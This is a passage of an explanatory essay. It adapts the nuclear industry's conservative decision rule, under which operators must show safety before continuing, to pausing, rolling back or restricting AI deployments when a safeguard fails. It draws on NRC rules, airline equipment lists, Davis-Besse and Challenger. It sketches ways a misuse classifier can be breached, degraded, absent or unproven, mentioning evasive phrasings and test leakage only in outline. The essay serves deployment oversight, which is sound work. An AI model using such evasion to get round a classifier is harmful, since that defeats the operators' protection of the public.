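# Conservative decision rules for pausing or rolling back AI deployments when a safeguard fails

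## What does a conservative decision rule say?

A conservative decision rule governs what people do when they run something hazardous and can no longer be sure that it is safe. Under it, they choose the prudent option over one that regulations merely permit. They must have proof that an action is safe before they go on with it, even if nothing shows that it is dangerous. The American nuclear power industry and its regulator arrived at the present wording between 2004 and 2014. Companies that run artificial intelligence (AI) models face a similar choice when a safeguard fails while people are using the model. The nuclear documents do not deal with AI, so applying the rule to AI is an argument by analogy.

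Suppose a company offers a chat model to the public. A misuse classifier (a second, smaller model) reads each request and answer and blocks any that seem to seek or give help with a weapon or with breaking into a computer network. One evening an engineer runs the monthly test. Last month the classifier blocked 95 of 100 dangerous test requests, and tonight it blocks 60. Nobody knows why, and nobody has seen any harm. Company policy requires a classifier to be in place, and one is, so the policy does not forbid the company to keep serving the model. Finding the cause will take days, but the duty manager has to decide tonight whether to do so.

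*Deployment* means making a model available for use, either to the company's own staff (internal) or to customers and the public (external). A *safeguard* is any measure meant to prevent or limit harm from the system, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, a misuse classifier, a monitor that watches what the model does, a sandbox that isolates it from other computers, or a limit on who gets access. When one safeguard is in doubt, the manager can *pause* the deployment, suspending it until a stated condition is met, such as a test score back at 95. (Companies can pause a training run or an evaluation in the same way.) She can also order a *rollback*, which replaces the running model or configuration with an earlier one, or impose a *restriction*, which keeps the model running with fewer users, tools or functions. A pause works whatever the cause, but a rollback helps only if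 a recent change introduced the fault. If users have found a new way around the classifier, last month's version will miss it too.

### The regulator's wording

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American reactors. Its *Safety Culture Common Language* (NUREG-2165, March 2014) describes ten traits of a healthy safety culture, meaning the shared values and behaviour that put safety ahead of competing goals, and divides them into 40 attributes. One attribute under "Decision making", "Conservative Bias" (DM.2), calls for practices that "emphasize prudent choices over those that are simply allowable". It also says that people must find any "proposed action" to be "safe to proceed, rather than unsafe in order to stop". The NRC inspectors' manual, *Aspects Within the Cross-Cutting Areas* (2019), says more clearly that the action must be safe "in order to proceed".

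Six examples follow the definition. Managers use conservative assumptions when they judge whether unscheduled work can go ahead. Leaders take a conservative approach, above all when information is incomplete or conditions are unusual, and they consider long-term consequences. Nobody rationalises an assumption to finish a task. Managers deal with degraded conditions as promptly as their importance for safety warrants, so a defect does not automatically shut down the plant. In the most concrete example, executives and senior managers are to reinforce the expectation that the reactor will shut down when procedures require it, when the margin for safe operation has shrunk unacceptably, or when the condition of the reactor is uncertain.

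The shutdown example also shows that "proposed action" in the definition includes continuing to operate. A reactor that must shut down when its condition is uncertain is already at power, so staying at power needs a justification as much as starting up does. Likewise, a manager who leaves a service running is proposing an action, even though the term may suggest something new, such as a repair or a test.

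Under the neighbouring attribute "Challenge the Unknown", people stop when conditions are uncertain and evaluate the risks before they proceed. They do not blame an abnormal reading on a faulty instrument until they have investigated it. Under "Accountability for Decisions", another neighbouring attribute, the licensed operators on shift at a reactor have both the authority and the responsibility to bring the plant to a safe condition when something unexpected happens, so they need not wait for an executive.

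The NRC staff state in the foreword that the document is informational and not a statement of policy. The agency's binding requirements appear only in laws, regulations, licences and orders, and they include operators' deadlines for restoring failed equipment. DM.2 describes how a well-run organisation makes decisions where those requirements leave it a choice.

### Where the two halves came from

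The regulator's texts addressed the burden of proof, meaning which side must supply the evidence, well before 2014. In 2002, inspections found serious degradation of the reactor vessel head at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and investigators named weaknesses in safety culture as a root cause. An NRC working group then drew up a list of things for inspectors to check. Its "Decision-Making" component, in the NRC's *Safety Culture Components for January 18, 2006 Public Meeting* (2006), sets a requirement to demonstrate that an option is safe before the plant accepts it, "rather than a requirement to prove it is unsafe". The NRC's *Components Within the Cross-Cutting Areas* (2011) states the rule most plainly. The plant's owner must "demonstrate that the proposed action is safe in order to proceed", and need not demonstrate that it is unsafe "in order to disapprove the action".

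Neither of these earlier components contains the preference for prudent over allowable choices. Unlike DM.2, they include a duty to review important decisions and check whether the assumptions behind them held. The 2014 document keeps a weaker form of this duty under another attribute. The verb also changes from "disapprove", which suggests a manager reviewing a proposal, to "stop", which also fits an operator running a machine.

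An earlier version of this preference appears in *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004), which the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, published in response to Davis-Besse. It states that decision-making practices should reflect the ability to distinguish "allowable" choices from prudent ones. That is weaker than the later wording, since a person can tell the two apart and still pick the allowable one, although the same list calls for conservative action when understanding is incomplete.

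By the end of the decade, the regulator and the industry were using different terms for the same thing. The industry asked for a common language, according to the NRC's *Safety Culture and Nuclear Reactors*, and four public workshops between December 2011 and January 2013 produced one. The Commission's 2011 policy statement had listed nine traits. The workshop panel added decision making as a separate tenth trait and judged it equally important. DM.2 appears to combine INPO's distinction with the regulator's burden of proof. This is an inference from comparing the texts, but it fits the workshops' purpose. INPO also published the shared language, as *Traits of a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture*.

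After the inspectors' manual adopted the new terms in December 2013, an inspector could cite "Conservative Bias" as the main cause of a finding. That practice seems to have ended. In *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process*, Gavrilas (2025) gave the commissioners a staff proposal to cut the labels from 23 to 3, arguing that choosing among them was subjective and took up inspectors' and plant owners' time. Since the NRC issued *Change Notice 26-022* (2026) in May, inspectors have classified findings only by broad area, such as human performance. The chapter that contains the trait's text was still in the manual's table of contents when the NRC (2026) reissued it in August. So the wording stands, but it will be harder to count how often inspectors blamed an accident or a near miss on a failure to follow it.

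INPO writes that its principles have a strong basis in plant events, and the 2014 text records what regulators and operators agreed on after discussing such events. Agreement among experienced people is worth something, but this history does not prove that the rule works, because it does not show how many accidents the rule has prevented or how many needless stops it has caused.

### What each half changes

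In the first case, a duty manager has neither half of the rule. She reads the policy, sees that it does not forbid keeping the model in service, and asks the engineer whether he can show that anyone is getting dangerous help. He cannot, because the requests that matter are the ones the classifier missed and nobody has a list of those, so the model stays in service.

If she has only the preference, she can no longer rely on the policy's silence to justify carrying on, because the policy equally permits pausing, rolling back or restricting the service. She has to rank the four options by prudence. This is an improvement, since whoever wrote the policy plainly did not foresee a classifier that is in place but only half working. But she still has no way to deal with missing evidence. If she believes that the 40 missed requests would be of little use to an attacker, she can keep the service running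 in good conscience and call that prudent.

The burden of proof falls on those who want to continue, who must show tonight that the service is safe with the classifier at 60. An hour's testing might show that the model's own refusal training stops the same 40 requests, in which case the service continues. If they cannot show that the service is safe in time, it stops in its present form, although nobody has found any harm.

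The burden of proof offers little protection if the standard is low. Suppose the policy counted a classifier as adequate if it blocked half of the test requests. The engineers could then meet their burden in one line by reporting that theirs blocks 60 percent. Only the preference would make the manager ask whether 60 percent is sensible as well as permitted, when restoring last month's version could perhaps bring the rate back to 95 percent within the hour.

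DM.2 does not specify how much proof is enough. A reactor operator has licence conditions and procedures that provide much of the missing standard, whereas an AI company would have to set its own beforehand or argue about it during the incident. The burden of proof also applies to each option separately, so the rule does not always require switching off. A manager who cannot show that full service is safe may be able to show it for a service limited to customers whose identity the company has checked. A rollback needs its own evidence, since the older configuration may have the same flaw. Stopping can also do harm, for instance to people who depend on the service, and the nuclear wording contains no method for weighing that harm.

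### Four ways a safeguard can fail

The falling test score is one of four kinds of safeguard failure. A safeguard is *breached* when it is working as designed but somebody gets past it, for example by finding a phrasing that the classifier does not recognise and receiving the forbidden answer. It is *degraded* when it still works but less well, as in the opening case. It is *absent* when it is not operating on some or all of the traffic, because an update routed requests around it or an engineer switched it off for a test and forgot to switch it back on. It is *unproven* when it is running and nobody has found a hole in it, but the evidence that it works is no longer valid. The company may have replaced the model behind the classifier, so that last month's results describe a different system. Or the test requests may have leaked into the classifier's training data, in which case a score of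 95 may reflect little more than memorisation.

The unproven safeguard is the hardest test of the rule. A breach, a degradation or an absence leaves evidence of failure, such as a transcript, a falling score or a routing log. An unproven safeguard has only a clean record, which would look much the same whether or not it worked, because a classifier that lets an attack through usually records nothing unusual. The decision therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. If critics must prove danger, the service continues for as long as nobody investigates closely, but if operators must prove safety, they have to stop or restrict it even when no fault is known. Stopping is hard to argue for because its drawbacks are visible to everyone, while the only argument for it is a gap in the evidence.

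Under the nuclear text, uncertainty about the reactor's condition is itself a reason to shut down, as is a known reduction in the safety margin.

Taken too strictly, though, this would rule out every AI deployment, because no finite set of tests can show that a classifier will block every attack. For an AI safeguard, "unproven" has to mean that the evidence the company relied on when it deployed the model no longer holds and nothing has replaced it. Even under this narrower definition, many of the safeguards that people doubt will turn out to have been working all along, and needless stops are most likely in these cases.

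### Release gates and the precautionary principle

AI developers commonly test a model against set criteria before they deploy it. Such a *release gate* can also place the burden of proof on those who want to proceed, but even a strict gate is not a conservative decision rule for a deployed model, because doing nothing has a different result after release. Before release, the model stays out of use if the developer does nothing, and the developer can wait another week for another test. After release, inaction leaves the model running, with users who have come to rely on it, and the exposure continues for as long as the developer is in doubt. The manager also can't rely on the model having passed the gate in the spring, because that result assumed a classifier that blocked 95 requests in 100.

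The *precautionary principle*, in its common form, holds that where an activity threatens serious harm, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off protective measures. Legislators and regulators invoke it when they decide whether to allow a pesticide, a genetically modified crop or a whole class of AI systems. Like the conservative decision rule, it lets people act against a danger before anyone has proved it, and it attracts some of the same objections. But the conservative rule applies once society has already decided to use the technology. INPO states that nuclear plants exist to produce electricity, and that production and cost control are necessary goals along with safety. The rule covers one plant or one model at a particular time, and the stop lasts only until somebody shows that the system is safe to run again. Someone who thinks governments should leave AI development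 alone can still want the duty manager to take a model offline when she cannot vouch for its classifier.

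## How do nuclear plants and airlines apply the rule when equipment fails?

A reactor control room supervisor rarely has to work out from scratch what counts as safe enough, as the duty manager with the half-working classifier had to do in one evening. When a pump or generator fails, the plant's licence already specifies how long the reactor may run without it and what the staff must do when that time is up. Airlines keep a comparable document for their aircraft. In both industries, people debated these limits long before the part failed, and the staff on duty rely on their own judgement mainly in situations the limits don't cover.

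### Conditions, actions and clocks

Every American power reactor's licence includes *technical specifications*, which legally bind its owner. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes a template for each main reactor design. The figures below come from *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants* (Revision 5, September 2021). The NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* web page lists Revision 5 as current, alongside a version that includes later approved changes. Plants replace the template's bracketed figures with their own.

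The basic unit is a *limiting condition for operation* (LCO), which states what equipment must work, or what range a measurement must stay in, while the reactor is in a given state. If the plant does not meet the condition, the specification gives a *required action* and a *completion time*, the deadline for finishing that action. In one of the template's examples, a pump fails and the staff have seven days to restore it. If they miss the deadline, they must shut the reactor down, whether or not anyone has shown that the failed pump has made it dangerous. They must bring it to hot standby within 6 hours and to cold shutdown within 36, both counted from the end of the seven days.

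The template gives each reactor state a number. In hot standby (Mode 3), the chain reaction has stopped, but the cooling water is still hot and under pressure. The water is cooler in hot shutdown (Mode 4) and below its normal boiling point in cold shutdown (Mode 5).

No list of failures can be complete, so the template has a default, LCO 3.0.3. It applies when staff cannot complete the required action in time and the specification provides no further step, when the specification provides no action for the situation, or when the specified action is to follow the default. Staff must then start to act within one hour and reach hot standby within 7 hours, hot shutdown within 13 and cold shutdown within 37. In the pump illustration, the specification has no entry for two failed pumps, so the default applies as soon as the second one fails. A gap in these rules therefore leads to a shutdown, whereas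 the gap in the AI company's policy allowed the service to keep running.

The time limit starts when somebody discovers the failure, which may be long after the part broke, so each limiting condition comes with *surveillance requirements*, tests that staff must perform at set intervals. If a test fails, the plant does not meet the condition. In principle, the same is true if a test is overdue. A working generator can therefore count as failed because its last test is too old, which puts the burden on the plant to show that a safeguard works.

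The template softens this in two ways. Staff may exceed each test interval by a quarter. If they find they missed a test altogether, they can delay declaring the equipment failed by up to 24 hours or one full test interval, whichever is longer, as long as they reasonably expect it to pass. A delay of more than 24 hours also requires a risk evaluation. For a monthly test, staff could therefore rely on that expectation instead of a test result for up to another month.

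Plants can also exploit written deadlines. In another of the template's examples, two linked systems have separate repair deadlines. If the systems took turns being out of service, a plant could in theory run indefinitely without both ever working at once. The template describes this loophole and requires the plant to set its own limit on the total time it can run this way.

### A diesel generator fails, hour by hour

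The pumps that cool a reactor need electricity, which normally comes from the grid. In the template's main case, a plant has two circuits from outside and two emergency diesel generators, which start automatically if the outside supply fails and must reach working voltage within about ten seconds. *No Undue Risk*, the NRC's history of reactor regulation, describes the diesels as critical to safety in a blackout. The NRC's *AC Sources*, which explains the reasoning behind one such specification, says that designers split the safety equipment into redundant groups so that the plant keeps its minimum safety functions if it loses any one group.

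Suppose diesel A fails to start in its monthly test at noon on a Monday. Under the NRC's common language for safety culture, a designated senior reactor operator on shift has the authority and responsibility to decide whether equipment is operable. She declares the diesel inoperable, which starts a 72-hour clock.

By 1 p.m. the staff must have checked that the outside circuits are live and correctly connected, and they must repeat the check at least every eight hours while the diesel is out. They must also look for other equipment outages that make the loss of the diesel more serious. For example, diesel A would power cooling pump A in an emergency, and diesel B would power pump B. If diesel A is out and pump B is already out for maintenance, the plant is relying on pump A, which has no backup power. Within four hours of discovering this, the staff must count pump A as failed too, which triggers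 the separate and possibly shorter deadlines for pumps.

The case for continuing to run the plant depends heavily on diesel B, so by noon on Tuesday they have to either establish that it does not share the fault that stopped diesel A, such as contaminated fuel, or start it to see whether it runs. The 24 hours allowed for this step is one of the bracketed figures.

Diesel A must be working again by noon on Thursday. If a late spare part delays the repair past then, the reactor must be in hot standby by 6 p.m. and in hot shutdown by midnight, 78 and 84 hours after the failed test. If the mechanics finish at 4 p.m., the staff may call off the shutdown. Otherwise, a manager who wants to stay at power needs either a longer completion time under an NRC-approved programme or some other relief from the regulator, even if she thinks the plant is probably fine.

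The deadline gets shorter as more of the four power sources fail:

| Out of service | Time to restore before the shutdown clock starts |
|---|---|
| One outside circuit, or one diesel | 72 hours |
| Both outside circuits | 24 hours to restore one |
| One outside circuit and one diesel | 12 hours to restore either |
| Both diesels | 2 hours to restore one |
| Three or more sources | None; LCO 3.0.3 applies immediately |

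Losing both diesel generators is worse than losing both outside power circuits, because with the diesels out, a single grid failure would leave the plant without any of these four power sources.

The template also covers the return to service. The staff may reconnect a repaired generator solely to test it. The monthly tests show the kind of evidence they need: the diesel starts from standby, reaches the stated voltage and frequency, then carries its load for at least an hour. This is a *restart criterion*, the evidence required before a stopped system may run again. If the reactor itself has shut down, the tests that apply to a higher state must normally be up to date before the plant enters that state. A plant can sometimes start up with equipment still out of service, after a risk assessment. According to an NRC explanation, the assessment must consider how likely the staff are to finish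 the repair before the completion time runs out. Individual specifications can rule out this exception.

### The airline's list

An airliner may be able to fly safely with a broken part if it carries a spare or does not need the part on that flight. The *minimum equipment list* names these parts and the conditions for flying with them broken. The manufacturer draws up a master list for the aircraft type, the regulator approves it, and each airline writes its own list within those limits. According to pilotJohn, a supplier of aviation equipment, an airline can dispatch an aircraft with a broken part only under its own list. James Albright, who runs a reference site for pilots, accepts that without any list everything has to work before the aircraft flies. The default is therefore to keep the aircraft on the ground, and each entry on the list is an exception justified in advance.

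*ED Decision 2014/004/R* (2014), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), includes a sample layout for the equipment list, which shows each item's repair category, the number installed, the number required for departure, and remarks. If an aircraft has two pumps of the same type and the list requires one, it can leave with the other broken, as long as it meets any conditions in the remarks.

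*Aircraft Maintenance & System Technology Committee Best Practices* (2024), from the American trade association NATA, describes the steps for handling a defect. Somebody enters the defect in the maintenance record, and a mechanic repairs the item or defers the repair. To defer it, a certified mechanic must deactivate and label the item before the aircraft flies again. Where the list calls for special maintenance or operating procedures, the airline must write out each step.

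A deferred repair must be completed within a time limit that depends on the defect's category. Sassofia (2017), a training company, lists the limits as 3 days for category B, 10 for category C and 120 for category D, all excluding the day of discovery. For a defect found on 1 June, the limits would expire at the end of 4 June, 11 June and 29 September. Category A has no common limit because each entry specifies its own, sometimes in flights or flying hours. Aviatize, a software vendor, traces the categories to an order of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and notes that European guidance uses the same letters. Albright says it is unclear whether the limits apply to private operators, and thinks it depends on how the regulator's authorisation and the list are worded.

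NATA adds that a list entry does not relieve the operator of deciding whether the aircraft is in a condition for safe operation. The list can therefore prohibit a flight but cannot require one. This reflects the preference for prudent over allowable choices. For example, an aircraft with three deferred defects, each permitted by its own entry, might still be a poor choice for a night flight into bad weather.

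### What the staff no longer have to argue about

The 72-hour limit for the diesel generator was set in advance, when no generator had failed and no customers were waiting for power. When the diesel fails, the staff only have to agree that it did not start. If they had to agree that the plant was unsafe, they might still be arguing when the 72 hours ran out. Rules like this replace a judgement about danger, on which reasonable people differ, with a fact that anyone in the control room can check.

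They also settle who may act. The NRC's common language lets the operators on shift stop the reactor themselves, and calls for the right person to make important safety decisions at the lowest appropriate level. Other hazardous organisations have a similar arrangement. *Decision Dynamics in Two High Reliability Military Organizations*, a study of two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, found that men at even the lowest levels could make important decisions. This saves time, and the person who notices a problem does not first have to persuade someone who is further from the equipment and more responsible for the budget.

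Reactors and aircraft differ most in their *safe state*, the condition people bring a system to when its protection is in doubt. A parked aircraft is already in its safe state when the crew consult the minimum equipment list. The list works much like a release gate that the aircraft must pass before every flight, and the aircraft stays parked if nobody acts. A reactor runs for months at a time and takes hours to bring to a safe state. It keeps running if nobody acts, so its rules need a deadline that ends in a shutdown.

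### Lines in the sand

Written limits cover only what people thought to measure, so a fault can develop for hours while every reading stays within its limit. For such cases, Ken Ellis, writing as managing director of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, recommends that people from several departments discuss what could go wrong and prepare a response before anyone goes ahead. He describes conservative decision-making as making each action progressively safer, particularly in an unknown situation, and places the burden of proof on those who want to keep operating.

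Hayes (2013), in *Operational Decision-making in High-hazard Organizations*, studied how people handle these situations by collecting and analysing stories from operational managers at a chemical plant, a nuclear power station and an air-navigation service provider. She chose managers who supervise front-line staff and connect them to senior management, so they hear about both equipment problems and delivery commitments.

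The nuclear site had two reactors with a combined capacity of almost 1,000 megawatts. About 650 people worked there, some 170 of them in operations. *At the Nuclear Power Station*, a chapter on the site, reports that when an anomaly was developing, the shift managers first followed the station's operating instructions. If the instructions let them continue, they then "put a line in the sand" by using their own experience to set a limit for that situation at which they would stop. This was a strong norm among the shift managers.

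Suppose a bearing on a large pump normally runs at 60 degrees, and the instructions require staff to stop the pump at 90. One afternoon it creeps up to 70, and nobody knows why. At two o'clock the shift manager announces that he will stop the pump at 78 degrees, or at six o'clock if the cause is still unknown. The instructions allow him to wait for 90, but he expects that at 77 degrees one more degree will seem trivial, as it did at 76. By committing early, he avoids a series of small decisions that each favour carrying on. His limit is stricter than the instructions, so it adds to the written rule without replacing it.

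Two other findings complicate any plan to turn these practices into written rules. The station had a comprehensive system for reporting and learning from incidents, but it was largely irrelevant to operational decisions about safety. At the chemical plant, operational managers did not accept the company's formal decision-making process because it left no room for experience and judgement. Hayes concludes that organisations should write rules about how to decide. Such a rule might require the shift manager to set a limit and tell others what it is, but let him choose the number.

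Her study shows that experienced managers limit their own discretion in this way and value doing so, but it does not measure whether the practice prevents accidents. Managers may recall the limits they kept more readily than the ones they moved, and the study includes only one nuclear site. Her book classes all three organisations as high-reliability organisations, so there is no badly run plant for comparison.

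### Why let a reactor run with failed equipment?

A nuclear plant may run for three days with a broken emergency generator, and an airline may fly for up to 120 days with a broken part. A strict reader could object that these allowances violate the principle that the burden of proof falls on those who want to continue.

Redundancy is part of the reason a short delay is acceptable. The plant's owner and the regulator have already justified running with one diesel out, assuming the other power sources work, and the checks on Monday and Tuesday test that assumption. The longer the repair takes, the more likely it is that a second source will fail before the first is back, so the completion time is an estimate of how long running this way remains justified.

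Shutting down also has risks. Nuclear fuel continues to give off *decay heat* after the chain reaction stops, several percent of full power at first, so the cooling pumps still need electricity. The template requires even a reactor in cold shutdown to have one outside power circuit and one working diesel generator, so a plant that shuts down because a diesel has failed still needs a diesel. During the shutdown, the operators have to take a hot, pressurised system through a series of changes. The grid that supplies the plant's outside power also loses the output of a large power station.

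The default shutdown rule has changed in a way that fits this reasoning. According to the Technical Specifications Task Force, a joint group of reactor owners, the 1975 version required pressurised-water reactors to be in hot standby within one hour. Since 1980, staff have had one hour to start the shutdown and six more to reach hot standby. They use part of the first hour to coordinate with the grid.

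Stopping short of the deepest shutdown is sometimes safer. In the diesel example, the sequence ends at hot shutdown because a plant that is still hot can make steam to drive a cooling pump without electricity. The Technical Specifications Task Force's *Change in Technical Specifications End States* proposed the same end point for many failures at another maker's reactors, and cited a risk analysis. The form lists the benefit as "Shortens Outages". When a change helps both safety and production, an outsider can't easily tell which one motivated it.

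The argument that stopping carries its own risks applies to reactors but hardly at all to aircraft. An aircraft is in no danger while it stays at the gate, so deferring a repair is justified only if there is redundancy or the part matters little to the flight. Airlines defer repairs because waiting for them would delay passengers and cost the airline money.

Fixed completion times are crude, because the plant gets the same 72 hours whether everything else is working or several other machines are under repair. Many specifications therefore offer an alternative, the *risk-informed completion time*. The plant's staff use a computer model of how failures could combine to damage the core to calculate how long they can wait, given what is out of service.

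The following numbers are made up. Suppose one outage may add at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of core damage. With a pump out, the modeled extra risk is 1 in 10,000 per year, so the plant would use up its allowance in about 36 days, but the template caps the time at 30 days. On day 5 a valve fails elsewhere and the extra risk rises to 5 in 10,000 per year. The first five days have used about 14 percent of the allowance, and at the new rate the rest lasts only about six more days, so the deadline moves from day 30 to about day 11. The template requires this recalculation before any planned change and no later than 12 hours after an unplanned one.

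The calculation does not include a number for the risk of shutting down. That risk still affects the size of the allowance, since there would be little reason to tolerate any added risk from running the plant if shutting it down were safe. The model can extend the completion time but cannot shorten it below the original fixed limit, because a plant can always fall back on that limit.

Whether that is acceptable depends on how good the models are, and the regulator has had doubts. In March 2012 the NRC announced that plants could apply to use the method. The Technical Specifications Task Force's *Response to NRC Questions on TSTF-505-A* shows that in November 2016 the agency raised concerns about the version it had approved. Two years later the agency issued an evaluation of a revised version. Vistra has since asked to use the revised version at Davis-Besse, the plant whose corroded vessel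 head led the NRC to look harder for weak safety culture during inspections.

Other time limits are getting longer too. In a notice, the NRC offered some plants seven days instead of 72 hours to restore one part of the system that sprays water inside the containment building. The default shutdown rule, LCO 3.0.3, is also under revision. The Technical Specifications Task Force objects that it makes a plant start shutting down within an hour no matter how little the fault affects safety, and has argued for up to 24 hours in low-risk cases. The NRC's *Callaway Plant Unit 1, Application to Revise Technical Specifications to Adopt TSTF-585* (2026) records one plant's request to make such a change, under the title "Revise LCO 3.0.3 to Require Managing Risk".

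These changes may reflect better knowledge, since a rushed shutdown over a trivial fault is unnecessary and has its own dangers. They may also be a slow retreat by a regulator whose industry earns money only while the reactors run. The documents don't show which explanation is right. In either case, the burden of proof stays with the plant, but staff who once had to produce a working diesel within a fixed time can now use a risk calculation to justify taking longer. The people who do that calculation work for the company that wants to keep the reactor running. If their model is wrong, the 30-day cap still limits how long the plant can rely on it.

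## Why did organisations that had the rule keep operating anyway?

The deadlines in a reactor's licence start when somebody finds a fault. In the autumn of 2001, NRC staff suspected a fault at the Davis-Besse plant that nobody could confirm without shutting the reactor down. They let it operate for about six weeks past the date they had proposed for an inspection. People faced similar choices the night before the space shuttle *Challenger*'s last launch in January 1986 and after the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in October 2018. They launched the shuttle and kept the aircraft flying. The French utility EDF instead shut reactors down in December 2021 and lost a great deal of money.

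### Six weeks at Davis-Besse

The head of a reactor vessel is a steel lid about six inches thick. At Davis-Besse, 69 tubes called nozzles passed through it and guided the control rods. Between November 2000 and April 2001, operators at four other reactors found cracked nozzles. The NRC worried more about cracks running around a nozzle than along it, because pressure could eventually blow the nozzle out of the lid and cooling water would escape through the hole. Cracks running along a nozzle would normally leak and be noticed in good time.

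*NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (NRC Inspector General, 2002) describes what happened next. In August 2001 the agency asked the twelve most susceptible plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait, which put the burden of proof on the plants. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refuelling outage on 30 March 2002. It sent photographs of the lid from earlier outages, but the NRC staff found them too poor to support its case. The company also told the staff what an extra shutdown would cost and warned that it might affect the region's winter electricity supply.

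The evidence against the plant was strong but indirect. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles, and three had the more dangerous kind of crack. FirstEnergy's own evaluation estimated that one to nine nozzles were leaking. The plant's licence allowed no leakage from this part of the reactor and required a complete shutdown within 30 hours of finding any. But inspectors could examine the nozzles only when the reactor was off. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, described a "Catch-22" in which the NRC wanted irrefutable proof before ordering a shutdown but needed a shutdown to get it.

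The law required less than that. The NRC may act whenever it lacks "reasonable assurance" that a plant is safe, and the director of its reactor office had drafted a shutdown order on that basis. On 16 November he wrote that nobody could assure adequate protection of the public without the inspections. The agency's lawyers did not object, and the draft reached the commissioners on 21 November.

Their assistants then asked why the plant would be safe on 31 December and unsafe a few days later, which became an argument against enforcing the date. The staff had no technical answer. They had chosen the end of the year partly to give the plants time to book scarce inspection equipment and avoid undue expense.

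On 27 November a senior NRC manager told FirstEnergy's president about the draft order and asked whether the company could do anything to persuade the agency not to issue it. FirstEnergy sent a list of measures that afternoon. It would shut the reactor down on 16 February, run it 7°F cooler until then, reduce maintenance on backup safety systems so that more of them stayed available, and dedicate an operator to accident response. One NRC official later told GAO that he considered the measures "window dressing". The staff did value the dedicated operator, but they learnt after approving the plan that FirstEnergy intended to give him other duties too.

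On 28 November, between 12 and 16 NRC staff met and voted twice. They first voted on whether to accept the offer or go ahead with the order, and three people chose the order. The manager who had called the meeting then asked whether they thought a nozzle would blow out, or some other serious event would happen, before 16 February. Everyone agreed this was unlikely.

In the first vote, a person could choose to stop the reactor on the grounds that too little was known about it. In the second, choosing to stop it required predicting an accident, which the three dissenters could not do. Within one meeting, the burden of proof had moved to the people who wanted to stop the reactor. The dissenters told the director that they did not feel strongly enough to file a formal disagreement, and he never issued the order. Two days later, the staff told the commissioners' assistants that the plant did not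 explicitly meet four of the agency's five safety principles but could run safely until February.

The reactor shut down on 16 February. Five nozzles had cracks, none of them immediately dangerous. In early March, during the repairs, workers found a pineapple-sized hole that nobody had been looking for, where boric acid in the leaking water had eaten through the steel of the lid. Only a stainless steel lining still held back the cooling water there. It was about a third of an inch thick, had never been designed to hold pressure, and had begun to bulge.

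The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) estimated that the fault in the lid, together with two faults found later in the emergency cooling equipment, had raised the chance of core damage over the preceding year by 6 in 1,000. It estimated the increase from the lid alone at more than 1 in 10,000. The plant stayed shut for two years. Lochbaum (2017), in *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, records a fine of $5.45 million, the largest the NRC had imposed up to that time.

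The Inspector General concluded that the extension was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. The NRC's chairman, Meserve (2003), rejected this on behalf of the whole commission in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel*. He replied that the agency considers cost only once it is satisfied about safety, and that the expert staff had agreed unanimously that there was no significant safety concern. The staff reached that unanimous agreement in the second vote, and he did not mention the first. GAO found nothing in the agency's records to support or refute either account, because the staff had not documented their deliberations and did not send FirstEnergy their reasons for a year.

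Cost was part of the discussion, as the staff told the Inspector General, but nobody can now establish how much it affected the decision. FirstEnergy's president said that if the agency's technical staff had remained unconvinced, a telephone call would have been enough for the plant to shut down voluntarily.

### The night before *Challenger*

Rubber rings called O-rings sealed the joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets to keep hot gas from escaping. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, spoke by phone with NASA managers. The forecast for the next morning's launch was below freezing, and cold rubber is slow to seal. The engineers recommended in writing that NASA not launch below 53°F, the lowest temperature at any earlier shuttle launch. Hot gas had got past some of the rings on that flight.

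NASA's managers disputed the evidence, with some reason, because gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F. One objected that the engineers were inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to confer, then recommended that NASA go ahead. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that the meeting had required them to prove beyond doubt that the launch was unsafe, whereas in a normal review the contractor had to show that it was ready to fly.

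Thiokol's engineers had drawn the line at the limit of their experience, much as a nuclear shift manager does with an unexplained temperature reading. They had no results from colder flights because there had been none. The flight records contained better evidence. When investigators later plotted every flight, they saw damage on all the launches with joints colder than about 65°F, and on only a few of the warmer ones. The engineers had a few hours to make their case and had not assembled the evidence in that form.

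*Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident called the decision to launch "flawed". It found that the officials who made the final decision had not heard about the written recommendation or the engineers' continuing opposition, and that they would very probably have waited if they had known all the facts. The people who reversed the burden of proof were a level below these officials. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, Marshall's project managers and Thiokol's executives rejected the calls for a delay.

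### A forecast of fifteen crashes

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. An automatic system that relied on a single sensor had repeatedly pushed the nose down. On 7 November the American regulator, the FAA, ordered airlines to add flight manual instructions for recognising the fault and switching the system off. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

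FAA staff then estimated that leaving the software as it was would lead to about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the US House transportation committee, presented the figure at a hearing in December 2019. He pointed out that the staff had assumed 99 out of 100 crews would follow the new instructions and react correctly within ten seconds, while many alarms were going off in the cockpit.

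The forecast of fifteen crashes was spread over decades, so it implied only a small risk for the few months that the software was supposed to take. If the forecast covered 4,800 aircraft, about the number then on order, each flying for 30 years, it implied one crash in every 9,600 aircraft-years. Fewer than 400 were in service by March 2019, so the four months after the FAA's order amounted to at most about 130 aircraft-years, and the chance of a crash in that time was a little over 1 percent. The NRC staff had reasoned in much the same way about the seven weeks at Davis-Besse.

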